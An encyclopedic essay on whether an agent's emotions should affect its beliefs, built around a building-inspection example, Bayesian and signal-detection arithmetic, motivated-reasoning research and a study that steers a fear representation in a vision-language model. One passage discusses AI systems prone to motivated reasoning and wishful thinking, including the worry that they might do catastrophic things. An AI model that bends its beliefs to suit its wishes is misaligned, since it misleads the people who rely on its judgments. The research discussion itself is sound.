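# Affect and Belief in Agent Models: Whether an Agent's Feelings Should Shape What It Takes to Be True

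## Perception, belief and affect in an agent

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings, forms beliefs about them and acts on those beliefs. People are agents, and so are some robots and computer programs. Researchers who model agents often give them affect as well, meaning emotions and moods or, in a machine, internal states that serve the same function. Psychologists, philosophers and designers of artificial agents agree that affect changes what people do, but they disagree about whether it should also change what an agent takes to be true.

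Suppose an agent inspecting buildings after an earthquake sees cracks in a wall and feels afraid. The cracks give it some reason to believe that the building is unsafe, and the question is whether the fear gives it any more. If it does, the agent may heed a danger it could not have put into words, but it may also condemn a sound building because something unrelated frightened it on the way there. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) manipulated an internal representation associated with fear in a vision-language model (an AI system that handles images together with text), which shifted how readily the model declared a damaged building hazardous.

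### From percept to action

Many designers of artificial agents use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. It is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners, and Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, connected it to working software, including an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. A BDI agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are the states it would like to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing.

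Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the cycle such an agent runs through. Sensors deliver percepts, which are raw inputs the agent has not yet drawn conclusions from. A belief revision function combines these percepts with the agent's existing beliefs to produce an updated, consistent set. From its updated beliefs and current intentions, the agent generates options, and a filter keeps those that look achievable. These become intentions, which must be consistent with one another, though desires need not be. The intentions determine the plan the agent carries out. Its actions change the world, and the next percepts reflect the change.

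The inspector's percept is a pattern of dark lines in a camera image. Its belief, held with some degree of confidence, is that the building is unsafe. The inspector may want both to finish the street before dark and to keep people out of danger, and it may decide to close the building. The same division applies to agents built around generative AI. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), a generative model may propose beliefs, as summaries or hypotheses, but the software around it should adopt and revise them by explicit rules.

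The percept is objective and the belief subjective only in a limited sense. The lines in the image depend on the wall and the camera, not on what the inspector hopes or fears, and a second camera in the same spot would record much the same thing. But percepts are incomplete and can contain errors. Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system receives wind readings from some aircraft, at some times and places, and never the whole wind field; they add that a designer's assumptions about sensor accuracy sometimes fail in practice. Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, therefore distinguish between the data in the environment, the part of it that an agent perceives, and the belief that the agent forms. An obstacle may hide half the wall, and one person may notice a sound that another in the same room filters out. Even "there are cracks" is already a conclusion,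 since a dark line can be a cable or a shadow.

Affect has no component of its own in this design. Rao and Georgeff assume that, in the settings they consider, the best action depends on the environment and not on the system's internal state. For example, how an aircraft should approach depends on the wind. An inspector whose fear influences its verdict breaks that assumption.

### Emotions, moods and where they come from

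Researchers agree that affect has valence, meaning that it registers something as good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, but they agree on little else. Rust (2026) reviews the disagreements in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*. On the most common account, an emotion is a fairly brief reaction to something in particular, such as fear of a tiger, while a mood lasts longer and often has no identifiable trigger. One proposal treats mood as a running average of recent emotional episodes, so a string of bad events leaves a low mood that isn't about any one of them.

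There is also a dispute over whether the word "emotion" should apply only where there is evidence of conscious experience. Modellers mostly avoid it. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, define an artificial agent's emotions by their function, as internal states whose causes and effects resemble those of human emotions. This definition doesn't imply that any existing machine feels anything. Under it, the inspector is afraid if it has an internal state that responds to threats, shifts its processing towards them and makes it more cautious.

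The cause of a feeling matters as much as its kind. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) imagine someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving child. Their feeling about the child is integral affect, because the thing they are judging causes it. Their good mood from the weather is incidental affect, which has nothing to do with the child but may still influence their decision to give. The inspector's fear is integral if the cracked wall causes it and incidental if it is left over from a near miss with a lorry on the way to the site, though the two may feel alike to the inspector.

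Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, treat integral affect as a defensible input to a judgment and incidental affect as an irrelevant one. This is a sensible first distinction, and incidental affect does influence beliefs. In a 1983 experiment they describe, Johnson and Tversky had people read newspaper stories chosen to raise or lower their mood and then estimate how many deaths various causes bring about. Those who had read the gloomy stories gave higher estimates, even for causes of death unrelated to the stories. But integral affect can mislead too. Fear of flying is integral to a decision about whether to fly, yet it may lead someone to drive instead, although driving the same distance is far more dangerous.

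Most theories of emotion make affect depend on belief. In the textbook version, a person feels fear when they believe that something unwanted might happen. How feelings affect beliefs is disputed, and the theories that programmers borrow give less help with this. The most popular of them is the OCC theory, named after the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins, which sets out the conditions under which each of 22 emotions arises. Sánchez-López and Cerezo (2019) point out in *Designing emotional BDI agents* that the theory does not specify how those emotions affect the agent's thinking. Anyone who builds an emotional agent on it has to decide that separately.

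### What the cracks alone support

To see what fear might add to the inspector's belief, we need to know what the inspector would believe without fear. Suppose that 10% of buildings of this type are unsafe after an earthquake of this size, and that cracks show in 80% of the unsafe ones and 20% of the safe ones. The inspector treats belief as a matter of degree, from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Philosophers call this degree a credence.

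The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes how an agent should change its credences when evidence comes in. The agent lists the possibilities, sets its credence in those the evidence rules out to zero, and scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1. The inspector has four possibilities to consider.

| Possibility | Credence before looking | Credence after seeing cracks |
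|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with cracks | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Unsafe, without cracks | 0.02 | 0 |
| Safe, with cracks | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Safe, without cracks | 0.72 | 0 |

Bayes' rule compresses this into one line:

P(unsafe | cracks) = P(cracks | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(cracks) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

P(unsafe | cracks) is the probability that the building is unsafe, given that it has cracks. Seeing the cracks raises the inspector's credence that the building is unsafe from 0.10 to 0.31, but the building is still more likely to be safe. Most cracked buildings are safe because safe buildings are nine times as numerous as unsafe ones, while cracks are only four times as common in unsafe buildings as in safe ones.

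The rule governs how credences change but does not set their starting values. An anxious inspector might start with a credence of 0.30 instead of 0.10, and the same cracks would then raise it to 0.63 without any error in the arithmetic. Subjective Bayesians permit any starting credences that are consistent with the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias. The disagreement hardly matters here, because the inspector knows that 10% of such buildings are unsafe and so has no good reason to start from 30%. When the base rate is unknown, as it often is, a starting credence that partly reflects temperament is much harder to fault.

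### Probability and utility

The inspector also has to decide what to do. In the usual theory of rational choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. Utility measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

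Suppose leaving an unsafe building open has a loss of 100, closing a safe one has a loss of 5, and correct decisions have no loss. Leaving the building open then has an expected loss of 0.31 × 100, or 31, while closing it has an expected loss of 0.69 × 5, or about 3.5. The inspector should therefore close the building even though it believes the building is probably safe. If people have already moved out, the inspector's belief that the building is unsafe stays at 0.31, but the loss from leaving an unsafe building open might drop from 100 to 10. The expected loss from leaving it open would then be 3.1, so the inspector should leave it open.

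This separation is basic to the theory. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, probabilities represent what the agent believes and utilities represent what it wants. Rao and Georgeff apply the same separation to the BDI agent, where probabilities go with beliefs and payoffs go with desires. Caution therefore fits naturally into the theory as part of utility, and so do some feelings. If the inspector expects to suffer agonies of regret over a collapse, that suffering lowers the outcome's utility. Lerner and colleagues distinguish such predicted emotions, which can enter the calculation like any other consequence, from the emotions an agent feels while it is deciding, which conventional models of rational choice leave out.

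The inspector's present fear should therefore not affect the 0.31, which was calculated from three numbers about buildings. Anyone who thinks it should must either show that the fear is evidence about the building, in which case it could go into Bayes' rule just as the cracks did, or give a reason for departing from the theory.

We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has kept belief and affect separate. The encyclopedia's article on Bayesian epistemology describes a person who refuses a cheap bet on something she is very confident about because she so dislikes the anxiety of gambling. The affect changes her choice without changing her belief. Similarly, an inspector that will not enter a building may think it is unsafe, or may think it is probably safe but find the risk unbearable.

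The boundary is also less clear inside the BDI framework than the arithmetic suggests. Logicians who formalise BDI agents usually add constraints that link the attitudes. Under one that Rao and Georgeff call weak realism, an agent that desires to achieve something does not believe that failure is inevitable. This constraint is meant to stop agents from pursuing the impossible. But an agent whose desire and belief clash can satisfy it by giving up either one, and giving up the belief for that reason would be wishful thinking. The order of the cycle ensures that the agent gives up the desire instead, because beliefs come first and the filter then tests desires against them.

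### Why modellers add affect

Although the standard theory manages without present feelings, some modellers include them because they want to understand or predict people. Patrício and Jamshidnejad design models for robots that assist people over long periods, and a robot that assumed its user reasoned perfectly would often misjudge them. In their model, emotions affect beliefs indirectly by biasing the process that forms them, with good feelings pushing it towards optimism and bad ones towards pessimism. They tested the model on 15 volunteers, using scenarios such as planning an outing around a weather forecast. The aim was to match each person's own account of their state of mind, so reproducing a distorted belief that the person held counted as a success.

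Another motive for giving agents affect is believability. Sánchez-López and Cerezo list virtual museum guides, interviewers, characters in interactive stories and sociable robots such as Kismet. People find all of these more convincing when they show anger or relief and vary their reactions to the same event. This is a reason for an agent to express affect, and perhaps to let it shape behaviour. It does not require affect to change the agent's beliefs, since a character can tremble at the cracked wall while its stored credence stays at 0.31.

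The argument most relevant to belief concerns limited resources. Reisenzein and colleagues report a common view that emotions are useful chiefly to agents that have little time or computing power and must act in a changing world they only partly know. Rao and Georgeff, without mentioning emotion, describe the problem such an agent faces. If it reconsiders its plan at every step, it wastes time it needs for acting, but if it never reconsiders, it will carry on after the plan has stopped making sense. The agent therefore needs a signal for when to reconsider, and fear could provide one with little computation. This is consistent with the functions that Reisenzein and colleagues find in the literature. Emotions may pass information about the value of things to other parts of the system, direct attention and processing to whatever set them off, and reorder the agent's goals or create new ones.

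The best-known evidence that affect is useful comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that helps to integrate emotion with thought. Lerner and colleagues report that these patients feel less emotion and, in financial games, keep choosing the riskier option, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understand that it is the worse one. The patients seem to have had sound beliefs about the options but failed to act on them. The studies are therefore good evidence that affect helps people to act well, but much weaker evidence that it helps them to believe what is true.

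### Where affect can enter

Fear can affect the inspector at several points between seeing the cracked wall and deciding to close the building. At some of these points, it changes the inputs to the inspector's calculation without changing the calculation itself.

- It can steer attention and search, so that the inspector photographs every crack and never gets round to the sound beams.
- It can change what the inspector reports seeing, for example by making it call a faint line a crack on less evidence than before.
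- It can enter the rules for revising beliefs, as in emotional BDI designs that let affect help to decide which of two conflicting beliefs survives.
- The inspector can treat the fear itself as evidence about the building.
- Fear can sustain a belief after its grounds have gone, which raises the question of whether the belief is still justified.
- Because a missed collapse costs more than a needless closure, a designer might build the caution into the belief and not into the choice.
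- In an artificial agent that plans and learns from reward, the value of an outcome can leak into the estimate of how likely it is.
- Language models have no separate store of beliefs to protect, and affect in a prompt or in the model's internal states may bend its reasoning towards one conclusion.

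## How affect steers attention and search

An agent's feelings can affect its beliefs by influencing which evidence it gathers. For example, an agent inspecting buildings after an earthquake may hope the next one is sound because it wants to finish the street before dark. That hope isn't an input to Bayes' rule, but it can influence where the agent points the camera, when it stops looking and which old records it retrieves. If the agent photographs the intact beams first and leaves once it feels reassured, it can apply the rule correctly to every photograph and still end up believing the building is sound, as it hoped.

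### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the best-known account of how people reach the conclusions they want, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person uses. People with an accuracy goal favour the ones that seem most appropriate, and people with a directional goal favour the ones that seem most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

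According to Kunda, however, people accept a conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Someone who hopes to succeed at university may recall more past successes than failures and then feel entitled to be optimistic, without noticing that a different hope would have brought different memories to mind. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

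Some of Kunda's best evidence comes from experiments on memory. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them all to recall their own behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted episodes and, in a second study, recalled them faster. When the researchers recruited known extraverts and introverts, both groups shifted their self-descriptions towards the favoured trait, but the shift was limited, and the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

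Critics had long argued that such results can be explained without a motive. Smokers doubted the US Surgeon General's report on smoking more than non-smokers did, but they may already have thought smoking was fairly safe. Kunda tried to rule out this explanation in a 1987 experiment with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Men's consumption made no such difference. This is good evidence that having something at stake affects what people find convincing, if men and women started with similar beliefs about caffeine.

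Kunda mostly set aside studies of what people choose to observe, so her theory is better at explaining which records the inspector calls up than where the inspector points the camera.

### Byrnes's model of attention

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, explains both kinds of search with one mechanism. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his picture of the brain as two interacting systems, one that learns and one that steers. Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, applies a similar division to belief. The brain has a world-model that constantly predicts sensory input. Prediction errors correct the model, and reward does not affect the correction. A separate system learns from reward, chooses actions, and keeps or drops thoughts according to their valence.

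This arrangement prevents the crudest wishful thinking. People who want their wallets to be full of cash still update their world-model when they look and see that the wallet is nearly empty, so they don't keep checking it in the hope of finding more.

The reward system controls the eyes, the hands and much of attention, so it determines what data the world-model learns from. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. This person can't adopt the belief at will, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty and avoid thinking about what they are doing. The world-model will then learn the belief from the stories in the ordinary way.

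Byrnes offers a model of how people can deceive themselves without planning to. The model assumes that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. Suppose someone wants to open a coconut. They hold the ending in mind ("and then the coconut is open") and look for a beginning that would plausibly lead to it. Because the ending is attractive, every thought that includes it gains some positive valence. The reward system keeps thoughts with positive valence going, so the person keeps searching until they find a method.

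Suppose the same person has designed a widget and tries to work out how it might fail. They have to hold a different ending in mind ("and then the widget fails"), which would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work. Every thought in the search takes on that ending's negative valence. The reward system drops unpleasant thoughts, so the person gives up at the first excuse or never starts. They may judge the faults they think of fairly, but they think of very few. Organisations get round this by appointing a red team, a separate group whose job is to defeat the plan, so that finding a flaw counts as a success for them.

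Affect can steer people away from arguments as well as faults. People learn from experience that engaging seriously with a good argument against something they believe may make them doubt the belief. If they dislike the prospect of doubt, they will also dislike the prospect of reading the argument, and may leave it unread.

*Backchaining causes wishful thinking*, an essay on planning, describes a similar bias that arises without any unpleasant feelings. A planner works backwards from its goal, and at each step it looks for one thing that would make the next step possible, but not for things that would prevent it. This works for physical actions because failures soon show. Someone who pushes a stick into a termite mound can pull it out and see whether it has termites on it. When the step is a belief, one supporting reason is enough for the planner to continue, and if the belief is wrong, often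 nothing reveals the mistake. Five independent assumptions that each have a probability of 0.6 may each look acceptable alone, but the chance that all five are true is only 8%.

Byrnes presents the coconut model as one way the process might work, and he supports it with everyday examples, not experiments. He also names an exception, in which a parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. The parent wants none of these outcomes, so their appeal cannot be driving the search.

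Byrnes's explanation is that anxiety captures attention involuntarily, as an itch does. Someone with a very itchy arm may drop each thought about the itch because it is unpleasant, but the next thought is about the itch too. Anxiety likewise keeps attention on the anxious feeling and its presumed causes, so the person keeps searching for dangers even though doing so is unpleasant. He has since compared the process to the reflex that makes people turn towards a sudden noise.

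The exception matters for the inspector because hope draws its camera to the sound beams, but fear can keep it on the cracks. One commenter on the post argued that worry is a major exception, because brains evolved mainly to prevent bad outcomes. Byrnes's model doesn't specify how often each mechanism prevails. Unless we know which one is in control, we can't use the model to predict whether an agent with a lot at stake will look for danger too little or too much.

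### How far selection can move a belief

Suppose that half the buildings on a street are safe, and the inspector starts with a credence of 0.5 that the next one is. It may choose its evidence in any way it likes, but it takes that choice into account when it updates. Its present credence must then equal the average of the credences it might end up with, each weighted by how likely it is to end up there:

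0.5 = Σ P(evidence) × P(safe | evidence)

This follows from the laws of probability. If the inspector expects its next look to make it more confident on average, it should already be more confident.

The equation limits how often selective looking can produce a high credence. Let q be the probability that the inspector ends with a credence of 0.8 or more. Those cases contribute at least 0.8 × q to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. Since the average is 0.5, 0.8 × q ≤ 0.5, so q is at most 0.625.

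An inspector that likes good news can reach this limit by picking a lenient test. Suppose 100 of 200 buildings are safe, and a test passes every safe building and a quarter of the unsafe ones. It passes 125 buildings, or 62.5%, and 100 of those are safe, so a pass justifies a credence of exactly 0.8 that a building is safe. The other 75 buildings fail, and the inspector's credence drops to zero for each of them. Its preference for good news has changed how its credences are distributed, but their average is still 0.5, and it is still right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

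The same limit applies if the inspector gathers evidence piece by piece and stops as soon as its credence reaches 0.8, because its average credence when it stops is still 0.5. However, the 0.625 is a probability based on the inspector's own starting credence. If that credence is badly wrong, the inspector may reach 0.8 more or less often than that.

The limit disappears when the inspector ignores how it selected its evidence. Suppose that 80% of the parts of a safe building look sound, compared with 40% in an unsafe one, and that the parts vary independently. If a randomly chosen part looks sound, the odds that the building is safe double. The hopeful inspector picks out sound-looking parts from across the road, photographs only those, and updates as if it had chosen them at random, so each photograph doubles the odds it assigns to the building being safe.

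| Sound-looking parts photographed | Credence if it ignores the selection | Credence if it allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The values in the right-hand column stay the same because the inspector would have brought back the same photographs from a safe building as from an unsafe one, as long as every building has at least ten parts that look sound. For every building on the street, the middle column reaches 0.8 after two photographs, and it can get as close to 1 as the inspector likes.

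Choosing evidence to suit a wish does little harm unless the agent also loses track of the choice. The person who reads fifty stories about violent socialists is misled only if they avoid thinking about the search that produced them, and Kunda's reasoners do not realise that they have consulted only part of what they know. An artificial agent could in principle keep a log of its searches and correct for them, which is harder for a person to do with their own memory. The same correction applies to the widget, since finding no flaws is weak evidence of a good design when someone has barely looked.

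### Paying not to know

People sometimes pay to avoid information. Ganguly and Tasoff (*Fantasy and Dread*, 2016) offered students tests for two types of herpes simplex virus, HSV-1 and the more feared HSV-2. The public broadcaster KPBS (2014) reported that students who did not want to know had to pay $10 to keep their blood from being tested, which was meant to show that they were avoiding the information itself. Only 5% avoided the HSV-1 test, and three times as many avoided the HSV-2 test. Their most common reason was that the result might cause them needless stress or anxiety.

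Another experiment in *Fantasy and Dread* tested whether people are drawn to information instead of avoiding it. Students could pay to learn the result of a lottery early, although the information could not help them decide anything and they would all open their envelopes by the end of the session anyway. According to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing*, nearly 43% paid to open the envelope early for the large prize, compared with just over 17% for the small prize.

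These results fit the idea that valence directs the search for information, since people paid to approach a pleasant subject and to avoid an unpleasant one. But the researchers measured what students chose to learn, not what they went on to believe. A student who refuses the test and keeps the same credence has avoided some distress without acquiring a false belief. The student would be mistaken, though, to treat the absence of bad news as good news. Avoidance was also limited, since about 85% of the students accepted even the HSV-2 test.

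Avoidance is common outside the laboratory too. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes an "ostrich effect" in which investors look at their portfolios less when the stock market is down. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined data on more than 560,000 people in 25 countries and estimated that 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. The estimates ranged from 24% for diabetes to about 40% for Huntington's and 41% for Alzheimer's, neither of which has a cure.

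The evidence that dread explains that ordering is thin, although the pattern fits. The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies and has a confidence interval from 2% to 81%. Most of the studies were observational, and some counted people as avoiders if they avoided doctors or never returned for a result, which people may do for many reasons. Anxiety correlated only weakly with avoidance (0.14), less than perceived stigma (0.36), information overload (0.26) and low trust in the medical system (0.25). The herpes experiment is better evidence that feelings about a result affect whether people seek it, while the survey data are more useful for estimating how many people stay uninformed.

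### Whether a capable agent could avoid it

Some evolutionary psychologists think motivated reasoning is an adaptation. For instance, people who believe their own self-serving claims may convince others more easily. If so, engineers could leave it out of an artificial agent. The essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues instead that the trait reduced fitness even in ancestral conditions and survives because evolution has not finished removing faults from human minds. Engineers might hope to remove such a fault too.

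Byrnes doubts that an AI system will ever do innovative science at a human level unless it can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking, choosing what to study and which ideas to pursue. But if it can, its desires control its attention, and it will be open to the bias in the widget example. A designer could build an agent whose desires never affected its beliefs, but only by making it much less competent or slower to learn.

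The first branch is stronger than the second. An agent that directs its own thinking needs a way to decide which thoughts are worth continuing, and the widget example shows how that can go wrong. The second branch is a judgment about what future systems will be able to do. In 2023, Byrnes gave GPT-4 as an example of a system that could not direct its own thinking. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before they answer, which moves them towards the first branch. Researchers now look for motivated reasoning in these models directly.

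Charlie Steiner challenged the first branch in the comments on the post, arguing that the bias is unavoidable only if the agent cannot adjust how it evaluates thoughts to suit the context. People have little control over this, but an AI system's evaluator might have settings the system could change, or might take the purpose of the thought as an input. The thought "the widget will fail" should count against the plan during planning, but as progress during a search for faults. A system that evaluated the two activities separately would have no reason to cut the search for faults short.

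Byrnes replied, with low confidence, that this probably would not work. He doubts planning and looking for faults separate cleanly, since a good thinker may mix them from moment to moment. An agent also has to divide its time between them, so it must eventually compare their value on a single scale. He thinks the agent would have to learn to make this comparison, because code written by people would be too rigid. If the separation did work, he expects the result would closely resemble an agent that had learned good habits of checking.

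Steiner's proposal seems more practical than this reply allows. Organisations already use red teams to find faults in other people's plans, and a developer could similarly divide planning and fault-finding between two copies of a model with different rewards. Byrnes's point about time still applies to whoever decides when to consult the fault-finding copy and how seriously to take its findings. If the planning agent decides, it has a motive to skip the review. A rule that every plan must be reviewed would prevent this, but some plans would be reviewed unnecessarily.

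### Habits of checking and rewards for accuracy

Byrnes's remedy is to change how checking feels. A person can make being wrong less painful, for example by tying less of their identity to their opinions. They can also come to take pride in looking for flaws, which is easier among people who admire the habit. Both changes raise the valence of the search, so it lasts longer. In many matters, people learn from ordinary experience not to deceive themselves. Hardly anyone does so about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would soon find out in the rain. The bias is more common in political beliefs, where being wrong seldom harms the believer directly.

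Byrnes suggests, half-jokingly, that future AI systems should read *Scout Mindset*, a book that encourages people to care more about seeing clearly than about defending their views. He expects a sufficiently capable system to recognize the value of accurate beliefs and adopt such habits unprompted. But he notes in the comments that people can found companies and invent things while holding confident, mistaken opinions on matters with no immediate consequences. Competence therefore does not guarantee that a system will adopt these habits. He adds that an AI system with good aims and some wishful thinking might accidentally do catastrophic things.

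In the same comments, Carl Shulman proposed the more direct remedy of rewarding AI systems for doing well in broad forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. Byrnes liked the idea as one motive among several. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes frontier models that developers have already modified to forecast well. Its author met developers whose systems had beaten the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket.

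Whether a reward encourages honest forecasts depends on the scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true credence. Suppose the inspector's credence that a building is unsafe is 0.31, and its penalty is the square of the gap between its forecast and the outcome, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If it reports 0.31, its expected penalty is 0.31 × 0.69² + 0.69 × 0.31² ≈ 0.21, and any other report has a higher expected penalty. If the penalty is the gap itself, without squaring, the expected penalty is 0.43 for reporting 0.31 but only 0.31 for reporting 0, so the rule rewards false certainty. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proved that the rule used by Good Judgement Open and several related platforms was not proper.

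Kunda reports that wanting to be accurate reduces bias only in people who know a better way to reason and can use it. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions thought harder but gave irrelevant details more weight. In Tetlock's experiments, telling people that they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they heard this before they saw the evidence. An agent that starts to care about accuracy only when it reports its verdict has already chosen which evidence to look for.

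Forecasting rewards also apply only to questions that someone eventually settles. Engineers could open up the walls of some of the buildings and score the inspector's credences against what they find. But the inspector should not choose which buildings they open, because its hopes could then determine which of its beliefs get tested.

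## How affect changes what an agent reports seeing

Suppose a frightened inspection agent has photographed a wall from all the required angles, and one picture shows a faint line. The agent reports a crack. A calm agent with the same picture reports nothing. Fear may have made the line look more like a crack, or it may only have made the agent more willing to call a doubtful line a crack. If fear changed the percept, the error carries into every later step. If it changed only the willingness to report, both agents have the same evidence, and anyone who knows how readily the frightened agent reports cracks can allow for that.

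### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides, from noisy evidence, whether something is there. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel heavier on some occasions than on others. Cracks produce stronger evidence than shadows on average, but some shadows look more like cracks than some cracks do. The observer will therefore make some mistakes wherever it sets its criterion, the strength of evidence at which it starts to report a crack.

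The hit rate, H, is the share of real cracks that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless lines that it reports as cracks. The theory converts these two rates into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from a signal and the average evidence from noise. An observer with a d′ of 0 can't tell signal from noise. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. An observer with a positive c needs strong evidence to report a signal, while one with a negative c needs only weak evidence. Both formulas assume that the evidence from signals and from noise follows normal curves of the same width.

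Accuracy mixes the two measures. Wixted imagines two people who have studied 25 faces and must pick them out among 25 new ones.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Person B | 0.98 | 0.50 | 74% | 2.05 | −1.03 |

Person B gets fewer answers right than Person A, but distinguishes old faces from new ones at least as well. The lower score comes entirely from Person B's readiness to answer "old". Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that Person B had the worse memory.

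### Adding fear to a model that inspects buildings

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the October 2026 study that manipulated a representation of fear, Xiaoshan Zhou of the University of Sydney applied these measures to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model acting as a building inspector. The model assessed 65 buildings photographed after real earthquakes. In the first stage, it turned the photographs into a structured description of each building and its damage. In the second, it chose a green, yellow or red (unsafe) posting based on that description, similar past cases and some inspection rules. According to the dataset's labels, 37 of the buildings were unsafe and 28 were not.

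To find a representation of fear, Zhou gave the model photographs of scenes that people had labelled by emotion, after removing any that showed rubble, war, floods or similar damage. Each photograph produces a long list of numbers inside the model, called activations. Subtracting the average activations for neutral scenes from the average for frightening scenes gives a direction, and adding that direction to the model's activations pushes it towards the state that frightening scenes produce. Zhou set the strength of the push using only the emotion photographs and fixed it before trying it on any building in the test. Researchers have found similar directions for emotions in other language models.

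| Condition | Unsafe buildings posted red | Other buildings posted red | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 1.521 | 1.354 |
| Fear added | 28 of 37 | 10 of 28 | 1.028 | −0.161 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 of 37 | 0 of 28 | −0.107 | 2.168 |
| Random direction of the same size | 12 of 37 | 2 of 28 | 0.922 | 0.904 |

Adding fear raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. The model flagged buildings more readily (its criterion fell by 1.515) but was worse at telling unsafe buildings from the others (its sensitivity fell by 0.493). When each posting is scored only as red or not red, accuracy rose from 58% to 71%, so a reader who looked only at accuracy would think the model had become better at recognising damage.

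The figures for the unchanged model can be worked out from the counts. It raised no false alarms, and z(0) is minus infinity, which would make d′ infinite. Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one case to each total:

H = (10 + 0.5) / (37 + 1) = 0.2763, so z(H) = −0.5938

F = (0 + 0.5) / (28 + 1) = 0.0172, so z(F) = −2.1144

d′ = −0.5938 + 2.1144 ≈ 1.521

c = −½ × (−0.5938 − 2.1144) ≈ 1.354

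The control conditions make it unlikely that just any disturbance of the model would have had the same effect. The random direction led it to flag only two more unsafe buildings, which could easily be chance. A happiness direction, built the same way and added at the same strength, led it to flag only one more. Zhou also planned to test sadness but couldn't make the comparison, because every strength that pushed the model towards sadness made it label nearly every scene as sad. The effect may therefore come from unpleasant emotion in general rather than fear in particular.

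### How much the building study supports

The evidence that fear lowered the criterion is much stronger than the evidence that it lowered sensitivity. If the unchanged model had wrongly flagged just one of the 28 other buildings, its sensitivity (d′) would have been 1.034, almost the same as with fear added. Adding fear would still have lowered the criterion by about 1.27.

Another of Zhou's tests casts further doubt on the loss. Zhou lowered the probability at which the unchanged model posted red until it gave 38 red postings, the same number as the frightened model. Its d′ was then 0.529. Lowering the threshold doesn't change the underlying scores, so d′ should have stayed near 1.521 if the formula suited the data. The formula evidently doesn't suit them well, perhaps because the two curves have different widths or because 65 buildings are too few. The same problem could explain some or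 all of the apparent loss under fear.

The study covers one model, one collection of emotional photographs and one set of buildings. Zhou tried only one random direction at the strength used in the main test, and five more at double that strength. The dataset's creators also drew their training and test buildings from some of the same earthquakes, so the past cases the model retrieved may have resembled the test cases unusually closely.

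The mix of buildings matters more for anyone who wants to use the method. In the test, 57% of buildings were unsafe, which favours a model that posts red often. If only 100 of 1,000 buildings were unsafe, the frightened model, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would flag about 76 of the unsafe ones and about 321 of the 900 safe ones, so four in five of its red postings would be wrong. That could still be worthwhile if missed hazards do enough harm, but the gain in accuracy would disappear.

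### Whether a lower criterion means an unchanged percept

Zhou interprets the result as a shift in the model's threshold for declaring a hazard. Such a shift does not necessarily mean that fear left the model's perception unchanged. Many psychologists have made that inference about people, treating a change in d′ as perceptual and a change in c as a change in how people choose to respond.

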